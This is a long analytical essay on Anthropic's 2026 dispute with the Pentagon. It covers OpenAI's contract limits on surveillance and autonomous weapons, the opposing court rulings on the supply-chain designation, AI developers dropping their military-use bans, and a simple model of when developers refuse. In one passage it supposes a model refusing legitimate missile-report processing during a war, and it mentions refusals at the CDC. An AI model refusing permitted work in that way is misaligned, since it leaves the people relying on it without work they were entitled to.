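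The wording OpenAI announced on 2 March comes closest to a binding ban, meaning one that forbids something the law would otherwise allow. It bars the Department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the Department "understands" this to cover "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The February text ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for constrained monitoring.

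Other terms only require compliance with existing rules. OpenAI's models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, this term does not stop the models from directing it. OpenAI argues that the contract fixes the rules as they stood when it signed, so a later change could not loosen the limits. That is plausible for the Department's directive on autonomous weapons, which the contract cites by date. But the contract cites the surveillance statutes only by name and year of passage, and lawyers normally read such references as including later amendments. Almost every legal opinion on the question went against OpenAI, according to thezvi.

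Technical safeguards depend less on legal interpretation than contract terms do. OpenAI says it supplies its models only through the cloud, runs and updates its own filters, and keeps security-cleared engineers and safety researchers involved. If this works as described, it is an advantage over Anthropic's arrangement. In March, thezvi credited Claude Gov with filters that could refuse requests, but the district court's later findings contradict this.

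But a filter, like a model's training, can't detect whether a judge approved a search. If it blocks a lawful request, the Department could complain that it isn't getting the use for "all lawful purposes" that its contract promises. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safeguards. The undisclosed section on oversight may settle which position prevails.

Some assurances are only statements of intent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflects the principle of "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). Responsibility is a loose standard, because a commander can be responsible for an attack that nobody individually approved. According to OpenAI, the Department also assured the company that the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its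 services without a new agreement. The contract wording OpenAI published does not include this assurance.

OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Department breaks the terms. It would first have to discover the breach, so its access to the system is important. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in the strike on the Iranian school, he said he did not know.

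Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* asks how the administration could accept the same restrictions from OpenAI, with stronger enforcement, that it had condemned when Anthropic wanted them. On weapons, the answer may be that OpenAI's restriction, as published, is weaker than Anthropic's. That explanation is less convincing for the March wording on surveillance, which appears to forbid something the Department could otherwise do legally.

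### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not ban weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person can exercise that judgement well before an attack, for example when a commander sends drones to destroy any tank in a marked area over the next hour and nobody approves each strike.

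Senior officials must review most new weapons of this kind before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. The directive is the Department's own policy, so its leaders can change it without a vote in Congress. In his January order, Hegseth did not mention the directive, but he told the CDAO to align existing AI policy guidance with his strategy.

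"Human judgment" in the directive also differs from "human control" in OpenAI's contract. A government lawyer could argue that no policy requires human control over the tank-hunting drones once the commander has sent them, in which case the contract would allow one of OpenAI's models to direct them.

OpenAI's main reply is that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, and its agreement covers only models in the cloud. That limit helps keep its models out of drones that must keep working after an enemy jams their radios. It does much less where the radio link holds, because a model in a distant data centre can send a drone its next target. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the restriction made no difference, since the model would run in the cloud anyway.

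Bloomberg reports that OpenAI is part of a team in a $100 million Pentagon prize competition, where its models will turn spoken commands into digital instructions for drone swarms. OpenAI says this complies with its usage policy. That is reasonable as long as the model only passes on a person's choice of target.

### Surveillance law and bought data

American surveillance law regulates how the government obtains information much more than how it analyses information it already holds. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally requires agencies to get a special court's approval before wiretapping someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over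 a week or more of a suspect's past locations.

Buying similar records is easier. Many phone apps pass their users' locations to data brokers, which sell them to advertisers and government agencies. In *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a brief filed in Anthropic's Washington appeal, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology argue that no statute stops agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to get. They add that intelligence agencies interpret the constitutional protections narrowly, and cite a 2021 New York Times report that intelligence analysts were using Americans' phone locations without warrants.

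Both groups campaign for stricter privacy law, but Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, describes the current rules in much the same way. In comments that thezvi reprints, he wrote that intelligence agencies can already use commercial databases to analyse Americans, and that language models will "turbocharge" the practice.

The government has internal rules, including a Defense Department manual on intelligence activities and a 2024 framework for commercially available information, but executive branch officials wrote them and can change them. Secret programmes are also hard to challenge in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge from lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not show that the government was intercepting their calls.

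### A month of location records

Suppose a security office at an American air base learns that a foreign intelligence officer has been meeting someone at a nearby shopping centre. The office buys a month of location records for 60,000 phones in the county. Each record gives a time, a position and an advertising ID instead of a name.

An analyst asks a model to find every phone that was at the shopping centre during at least two of the foreign officer's visits. The model writes the code and finds 400. It then works out where each phone is overnight and checks those places against property records to produce a list of likely names. It also summarises each person's movements over the month, including visits to a church, a cancer clinic and a divorce lawyer.

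One of the 400 people may be the contact. At half an hour per phone, an analyst would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, to examine all 400 by hand, so the office would once have had to choose a few. The shortage of analysts, rather than the law, protected the other people in the records, and the model removes that protection.

Under Anthropic's terms, the search looks like mass surveillance, because almost all of the 400 people are under no particular suspicion. The office could reply that it is looking for one spy and that 400 people are not a "mass". As thezvi points out, "domestic mass surveillance" is not a standard term in American law. Anthropic would also be unlikely to find out about the search, so the ban would work only if the office's staff respected it.

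Under a plain "any lawful use" term, the office's lawyers would ask whether the office had bought the data legally and whether the search served an authorised purpose, such as catching spies. If both answers were yes, the analyst could examine all 400 phones, and the contract would add no limit.

OpenAI's March wording mentions bought data, so an ordinary reader would take it to forbid at least the list of names and the summaries. Carson played an "evil" general counsel to look for ways around it. He argued that FISA defines surveillance in terms of intercepting communications, so analysing records sold to the government would not count. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest watching someone over time, so a single search would not count either. He also pointed out that "the Department understands" is weaker than a flat prohibition.

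The argument about the definition of surveillance is not very convincing. OpenAI's wording expressly covers data the government buys, and those words would have little purpose if buying and analysing data could never be surveillance. The argument about single searches is better, although reconstructing a month of someone's movements is hard to distinguish from tracking them. The word "intentionally" is another loophole, because the office could say its target was the foreign officer. Carson thought that the clause was an improvement if officials applied it in good faith, and that it might go further than existing law.

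### Who should set the limits

The military can object to these bans without wanting to do what they forbid. According to GovConWire, the Department told Anthropic that it follows the law and would not use AI for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that the company should therefore allow every lawful use. Hegseth argued more broadly that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide what the armed forces do.

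There are good arguments for this view. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress who permits too much or too little, but they cannot remove the head of a software company. A developer can also change its usage policy at any time, perhaps after a change of owner or a staff revolt. And a military that uses models from four developers might have to follow four lists of forbidden uses. An officer planning an operation would need to know which model may read which file, and might have to wait while lawyers argued over the meaning of "mass", a delay that could get people killed in a war.

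Khlaaf, who is very critical of the military's use of language models, agrees with part of the argument. She told The Intercept it was worrying that private companies could make "determinations in warfare that are ultimately state obligations". She is concerned about companies that help recommend targets as well as those that restrict how a government uses their models.

The military's argument is strongest against a supplier that could interfere with an operation under way. It is weaker against one that declines a type of work in advance, because the Department can buy from somebody else, as it did. The argument also depends on elected representatives having made a decision for the military to follow. Congress has not stopped agencies from buying Americans' location records, and the Department itself wrote the main American rule on its use of autonomous weapons. In these areas, "any lawful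 use" leaves the choice mostly to officials and their lawyers.

Contracts are a poor substitute for legislation, whichever side writes them. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, calls the current approach "regulation by contract" and doubts that it suits issues such as surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). A developer's ban covers only its own model and stops applying if the military changes supplier, whereas a law would cover every supplier and any software the military builds itself.

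In April 2024 the US House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Senate never voted on it, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Limits on military AI have a better chance in the annual defence bill, because Congress passes one every year. Lawmakers were still negotiating the current bill in early December 2026, according to The Washington Sun.

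International rules will take longer. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported. Experts have two years to produce a text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

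## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute over "all lawful uses" began in autumn 2025, when the Defense Department wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, an office tool, and told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions first. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. By early March 2026 the Department had formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the Department was entitled to do so.

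Judge Rita Lin gave the fullest account of these events in August, when she decided Anthropic's lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The government disputed few of the facts in her account and argued mainly about what they meant.

### Three months of talks

Emil Michael and Dario Amodei negotiated by email from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. On 15 January Amodei wrote that Anthropic based its limits on what it knew about how its models fail, and that it was "not second-guessing" the way the Department ran its operations. He offered more than once to help the Department move to another supplier if Anthropic was the wrong one.

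Michael later made two complaints about Anthropic's conduct in this period. In a declaration for the lawsuit, he wrote that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that the Department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Michael described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin saw it as an offer to relax the limits, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say over operations. Allowing exceptions is less restrictive than a flat ban, but Michael had a point, because an officer who needed an exception during a missile attack would have to wait for Anthropic to answer.

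His other complaint was that an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Department's software vendors, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin did not name the operation, but it was probably the Maduro raid, which Axios had identified as the start of the feud. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei had told the Department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

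Meanwhile, both sides were arguing in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and Hegseth issued his order on "any lawful use". The press quoted Hegseth as saying the Department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael and Amodei each complained about the publicity in their emails.

### The ultimatum

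Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, also attended, and the government did not contest her description of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure. But he said the Department had other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it.

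Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, the Department would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it working with any part of the government. Hegseth suggested that he could instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The 1950 law lets the president make companies give priority to orders for national defence.

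Lin thought these threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. A supplier can be both, though, and a military that relies heavily on a company it distrusts has a real problem. Still, the remedy is odd, because someone who feared that Anthropic would plant hidden behaviour in Claude would hardly want to force the company to deliver more of it.

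Amodei refused on 26 February. In a public statement, he accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. But he wrote that some uses were beyond what current technology could do "safely and reliably", and that the company could not "in good conscience" give the Department the access it wanted.

### The orders of 27 February

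At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but agencies such as the Defense Department had six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out.

Hegseth posted his own order on X a little over an hour later. He accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and told the Department to designate it a supply-chain risk. He also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have forced Amazon to choose between its Pentagon contracts and hosting Claude for ordinary companies. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute gave Hegseth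 the power to impose the ban.

Civilian agencies acted quickly. The Office of Personnel Management immediately blocked Claude, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude the next day, a Saturday. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which like the commission has no role in warfare, also cut off Anthropic.

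The legal paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote his four-page risk memo on Monday 2 March, describing Anthropic as a hostile party and an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth signed the formal designation on Tuesday, and Anthropic received it on Wednesday. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here".

The government later argued that these continued talks proved it was not punishing Anthropic for its public statements, because otherwise it would have ended the talks. Lin drew the opposite conclusion, as she thought officials would have quietly made a deal once they had made a public example of the company. On either reading, the talks over a new contract make it hard to believe that Michael expected Anthropic to sabotage his systems.

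### Two laws and two lawsuits

Hegseth relied on two statutes, each with its own definition of a supply-chain risk. Anthropic needed a separate lawsuit for each, because challenges under the newer law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. It filed both on 9 March.

| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
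| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Ruling | Designation struck down, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

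Congress passed the 2010 law because it feared that foreign-made components might contain counterfeit parts or malicious code. The Department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The law lets the defense secretary skip most of the usual steps for excluding a contractor, on the assumption that the target will usually be a foreign enemy.

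### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin blocked the designation made under the 2010 law, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Her main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. She treated remarks by Hegseth and Michael as direct evidence of motive. Hegseth had complained of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

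The government replied that the contract was the problem, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. This is a serious argument, because Amodei had campaigned on AI safety for years without losing any government work, and the dispute began only when he rejected the Department's terms.

Lin rejected it for two reasons. The same restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Department gave Anthropic a top secret clearance and nobody recorded a supply-chain concern. The government's lawyers had also written that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever its contract said. If so, Lin reasoned, signing the contract would not have prevented the designation, so the refusal to sign could not explain it. This second argument goes a little too far, because a company that signs willingly may be less likely to cheat. But a refusal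 is weak evidence of a plan to commit sabotage, and the Department had no other evidence of one.

Lin held that Congress aimed the statute at covert acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary just because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". Otherwise, the defense secretary could apply the label to any company he found difficult.

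The Department had also broken its own procedures. Its rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The statute requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees, but they did not discuss any milder measures, including the most obvious one, which was to stop buying Claude.

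Lin also found that the Department should have told Anthropic its reasons and let the company respond before acting. A short exchange could have corrected Michael's belief that Anthropic could switch off an installed model. The government said the 2010 law allows it to keep sensitive reasons secret, but it had filed its entire record on the public docket.

At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not answer yes or no. Lin cited the exchange in her ruling to show where the government's argument could lead.

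Anthropic did not win everything. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and ruled in favour of some agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. She also left the Department free to choose other suppliers and to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

### The appeals court's ruling

The designation under the 2018 law has stayed in force. On 8 April three judges of the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend it while the case continued. The judges wrote that Anthropic's refusal prompted Hegseth's decision, in an order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Krumins and Ligon recount that the judges weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

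The same panel upheld the designation on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. According to Bot Mutiny, they held that the Department had "ample support" for finding that Claude posed a risk the 2018 law covers, regardless of whether the Department or its contractors had built the model into its systems.

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. His concern did not depend on Anthropic intending sabotage. The majority thought Hegseth, not the court, should balance the risks of a new technology. It also rejected the claim of retaliation.

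At the argument in May, the judges had described the model in terms that fit every frontier model. Katsas said the government would still be concerned that it was "unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May argument, she had been the panel's critic of Hegseth's decision, and Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, agreed with her that using an untried blacklisting power was "fundamental overreach", Courthouse News reported.

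The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was an "adversary", whereas the 2018 law refers to "any person". The 2018 law also uses "manipulate", which can be a milder word than the other law's "subvert". A developer that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is arguably manipulating how the model works, even if the developer means no harm and does so openly.

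If that reading of the law covers open training of this kind, the Department could exclude any developer, because they all train their models to decline some requests. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and argues that Congress's words show it had different threats in mind.

The courts considered the same refusal, posts and few days but disagreed about retaliation, and the wording cannot explain why. Lin thought officials were punishing a critic, while the majority accepted that they were responding to a supplier's terms. Both explanations could be partly true, since Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and criticised them in the same statement. The courts also differed in how far they would trust the defense secretary's judgement. Lin accepted that she owed the government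 deference on national security but wanted evidence for its fears, and she found almost none.

### Dependence, trust and the right to refuse

The government's best argument is that Claude could refuse a military task at a critical moment even if Anthropic acts in good faith. Suppose a command uses Claude to sort reports of missile launches, and installs a new version that Anthropic has made slightly more cautious. The new version passes its tests but then, on the busiest night of a war, refuses to process reports of attacks on a city because they resemble something it has learned to avoid. Nobody at Anthropic intended this or can see it happening, and the command has no other model ready. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 were a small-scale version of this.

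Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military can't do without keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

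This is a strong argument for testing models thoroughly and keeping a backup, and a fair reason to prefer a developer that has no objection to the work. It is much less clear why it would justify a supply-chain designation. Dunbar told the judges that Hegseth could decline new versions of Claude if he doubted his own tests. The majority answered that the military can't make do with an ageing model. That is a good reason to change supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with.

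Government lawyers said that ordinary purchasing powers would not be enough to address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. The argument has some merit, because Claude reached Maven through Palantir and the Department could not remove it just by cancelling a contract with Anthropic. But the Department could have told Palantir to replace the model. Lin noted that Michael had not mentioned the subcontractor problem in his memo.

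The Department's behaviour also counts against the idea that it feared sabotage. American forces started bombing Iran the day after Hegseth's post, while Claude was still in Maven, and his order required Anthropic to keep supplying the Department for up to six months. The Department may have accepted the risk because it had no replacement installed, but that is still a surprising amount of trust to place in a hostile party. In April, White House officials were also discussing cooperation with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

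Anthropic made two arguments, one about reliability and one about rights, and the one about rights is stronger. A sensible customer would heed the company's warning that Claude was not ready for autonomous warfare, but the Department can test readiness itself, and readiness may change with the next model. Publishing the warning with test results would have given commanders the same information and left the decision to them.

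The objection to mass surveillance concerns what a government should be able to learn about its citizens, so no test can settle it. Hegseth argues that elected leaders should decide, but that does not mean a company must sell its product for every lawful purpose, and even Thayer accepts that it may decline.

Anthropic's conduct gave the Department some grounds for irritation. In an internal memo of 27 February, which leaked the following week, Amodei described the safeguards in OpenAI's new agreement as "safety theater" and called much of what OpenAI and the Department were saying about them "straight up lies". Government lawyers cited the memo as evidence that the company was untrustworthy. Lin gave it no weight in judging the designation, because the article that revealed it appeared a day after Hegseth signed. A customer might reasonably stop trusting a supplier over such remarks, but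 the Department announced that it had lost trust before it had seen the memo.

### Removing Claude

On 5 March the Department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, by the start of September. Lin blocked the designation under the 2010 law in a preliminary order on 26 March, but that order did not oblige the Department to keep using Claude, and the designation under the 2018 law still applied.

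The Department seems to have missed its deadline. By Michael's count, about a tenth of its classified work had still not moved to other suppliers on 10 September. That tenth could be measured in users, prompts or pieces of software. It may be the hardest part to move if it consists of tools that staff built around Claude and have to rebuild for another model.

The Department has published no test scores to support Michael's report that Maven's users prefer the replacements, so outsiders cannot tell how the new models compare with Claude. If the exclusion ends, Claude would return as one option among several, and its refusals would matter less.

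### What contractors may do

In the spring, several law firms warned their contractor clients that the orders might apply very broadly, and companies that had built Claude into their products began looking for ways to stop using it. In a brief to Lin, trade associations described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Their members did not know what to do about work that Claude had already helped to produce.

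On paper, the two rulings make the legal position clearer. Because Lin blocked Hegseth's boycott, defence contractors may do business with Anthropic that has nothing to do with the military. She also blocked Trump's ban, so civilian agencies may buy Claude. But the exclusion that the appeals court upheld covers both the Department's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

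A company that makes helicopters for the Army and for hospitals can, for example, use Claude to answer questions from hospital customers but cannot build it into the Army's maintenance software. Other cases are harder, such as an engineer who uses Claude to check a part that goes into both aircraft, or Army software containing code that Claude wrote in 2025. The contract may forbid using Claude to produce or update that code, even though the code is not itself Claude. The Pentagon's chief information officer told officials to put the ban into all current and future defence contracts, so the company's lawyers need to read the clause in each one.

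Many contractors may decide that keeping Claude only for civilian work is too much trouble. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Blank Rome, suggests that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. A firm that kept Claude for civilian work would have to pay for two sets of tools and be able to prove that nobody had used Claude for Pentagon work. For a company that earns most of its money from the Pentagon, dropping Claude is simpler. Hegseth could therefore achieve much of his boycott even though he had no authority to order it.

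### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit, rather than the panel of three, to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A week later, Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, filed a brief in support, as did a group of former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

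Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case. Since 2018, the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases. That is a small sample, and courts of appeals turn down most requests for rehearing. Still, this case is a better candidate than most because the panel was divided, the law had never been used this way before and a ruling in California conflicts with the panel's.

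The full court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November. The California case may also resume. The government appealed against Lin's preliminary order of March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the court in Washington ruled.

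## How competition affects developers' willingness to serve the military

While Anthropic was in court, its main rivals were agreeing to supply the Pentagon. Two of them, OpenAI and Google, had forbidden much of this work. Both lifted their bans before the Defense Department began asking developers to accept "all lawful uses", so the department's demand cannot fully explain the change.

### How the bans disappeared

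Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as activities with a high risk of physical harm. The company then rewrote the policy page without announcing the change, keeping the bans on harming people and developing weapons but dropping the ban on military use. A spokesperson, Niko Felix, told The Intercept that the aim was a clearer set of principles (*OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*, 2024). He later added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

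The change was large because most military work does not involve building a weapon. An army that used ChatGPT to schedule fuel deliveries would have broken the old rule but, on most readings, not the new one. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told The Intercept that the new wording left room to support military operations as long as nobody was developing weapons "narrowly defined".

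In June 2024 Anthropic made its first exceptions for government customers, but only for models below a certain level on its own scale of danger. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors. Clegg (2024) wrote in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that one contractor, Scale AI, was already adapting Llama to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

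Google followed on 4 February 2025, when it replaced its AI principles. Since 2018 they had ruled out AI "for use in weapons" and AI whose main purpose was surveillance, according to Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025). The new principles have no list of forbidden applications. In *Responsible AI*, Google promises to respect widely accepted principles of international law and to check that a project's benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks".

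Anthropic continued to loosen its own terms. In October 2025 a source told Axios that the company planned to let customers such as the Defense Department conduct cyber operations with Claude Gov, provided a person was involved. The plan would also let Claude make recommendations about foreign intelligence and write material for war games. By January 2026 only two of Anthropic's larger restrictions were still in dispute.

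### Why they changed

Developers had commercial reasons beyond immediate revenue to want the military as a customer. A shortage of revenue is a poor explanation by itself, because the prototype agreements were small compared with what the developers earned elsewhere, and Meta gave Llama away. Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, links Meta's decision to its campaign for open models, which would be easier to defend against regulation if the Pentagon relied on them. For the other companies, military approval could help with sales to contractors and civilian agencies.

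Government pressure explains the events of 2026 much better than those of 2024. Two months before OpenAI changed its policy, the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, said that most commercial AI systems were not yet mature enough to meet the Department's ethical principles, which put little pressure on developers to supply them. The White House did encourage the companies. On 24 October 2024 it issued a memorandum on using AI for national security, and OpenAI (2024) published a statement the same day welcoming the memorandum's support for more chips, electricity and data centres. A developer that needs permits and power stations has good reason to be useful to the government, even without threats.

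The companies mostly give a third explanation, that democracies need good AI to defend themselves. Google wrote that democracies should lead in AI development, and Clegg wanted American open models to succeed over Chinese ones. In its principles for national security work, published in July 2026, OpenAI attributed its change of approach to "changes in AI capabilities, safeguards, and the global threat environment". These beliefs may well be sincere, but they also suit companies that want government customers, so the statements are weak evidence of motive. Anthropic's behaviour is better evidence. It spent two years expanding its military work and then accepted a heavy penalty to keep two limits, as one would expect from people who believe in both the work and the limits.

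Google could have made the same argument about democracies in 2018, when it gave up Project Maven, so belief doesn't explain the timing. One thing that had changed by 2025 was that several companies could supply similar models. In its post, Google says it will consider whether a project needs specially developed technology or relies on "general purpose, widely-available technology", presumably because withholding technology achieves little if the customer can buy it from another company.

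Competition didn't push every developer into every kind of military work. OpenAI says it initially stayed out of classified deployments because its safeguards were not ready. According to thezvi, it was happy to leave that burden to Anthropic. On this evidence, competition and beliefs about national security probably did most to lead developers into military work in 2024 and 2025, and government pressure became important when the Pentagon demanded that they drop their last restrictions.

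### A simple model of refusal

A formula can show how these motives interact. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to allow one particular use, such as analysing bulk data about Americans. It refuses when

c + (1 − q)h > v + p

The left side is what the developer gains by refusing. Refusing avoids c, the damage that accepting would do to the developer's reputation and its relations with staff. It may also prevent a harm, h, measured by how much the developer cares about it. Refusing prevents the harm only if no rival supplies the same thing, so the formula multiplies h by 1 − q, where q is the chance that a rival does. The right side is what the developer loses by refusing, which is the profit, v, and any penalty the government imposes, p.

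If c = 2, h = 6, v = 1 and p = 5, a developer loses v + p = 6 by refusing. It gains c + (1 − q)h, where q is the chance that a rival steps in. If q is 1/4, the developer gains 2 + 4.5 = 6.5, so it refuses. If q is 1/2, it gains only 5, so it accepts. Its decision changes at q = 1/3. In general, the developer does better by refusing when q is below 1 − (v + p − c)/h.

The next table keeps h at 6 and v at 1, and varies the penalty and the cost of accepting.

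| Penalty for refusing (p) | Refuses if accepting costs 2 (c = 2) | Refuses if accepting costs 4 (c = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always | Always |
| 3 | When q is below 2/3 | Unless a rival is certain to supply |
| 5 | When q is below 1/3 | When q is below 2/3 |
| 7 | Never | When q is below 1/3 |

With no penalty for refusing, this developer refuses even if a rival is certain to take the work, because the profit is too small to justify upsetting its staff and customers. With a penalty of 5, its decision depends on whether a rival would take the work. This suggests that competition weakens a developer's limits most when the customer can also punish refusal.

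In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and a careless winner may cause a disaster for everyone. More teams and greater hostility between them can raise the risk. So can better information about each other's abilities, since a team that knows it is slightly behind may cut safety to catch up.

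The refusal formula gives the same result for extra competitors, because each new supplier raises q. It gives a different result for information, because a developer that learns its rivals will also refuse becomes more willing to refuse itself. Military supply also has no single winner, since the Pentagon can buy from everyone. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, is closer to this situation. It treats safety as a collective action problem, in which companies that would all prefer higher standards may still lower them for fear of being undercut, and argues that trust between them makes cooperation easier.

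### Refusing together

If developers could rely on one another to refuse a disputed use, the chance that at least one rival would supply it (q) would fall sharply. A single company willing to sell to anybody would prevent this. Suppose a developer has three rivals, and each is independently 50 per cent likely to supply the use. The chance that at least one does is 87.5 per cent. For q to fall below one third, each rival would have to be about 87 per cent likely to refuse.

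If the other three developers firmly commit to refusing, q is zero. In the first example, refusing is then worth 8 and accepting 6, so the fourth developer does better to refuse too. But the only company willing to supply the Pentagon could charge more. If that raised v from 1 to 4, accepting would be worth 9, and the developer would do better to accept.

Employees at Google and OpenAI asked for this kind of joint stand in February 2026. In their letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", they urged the two companies' leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" against the Pentagon's demands (quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). They also accurately described the danger, writing that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in" (quoted in OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon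 on AI safeguards*, 2026).

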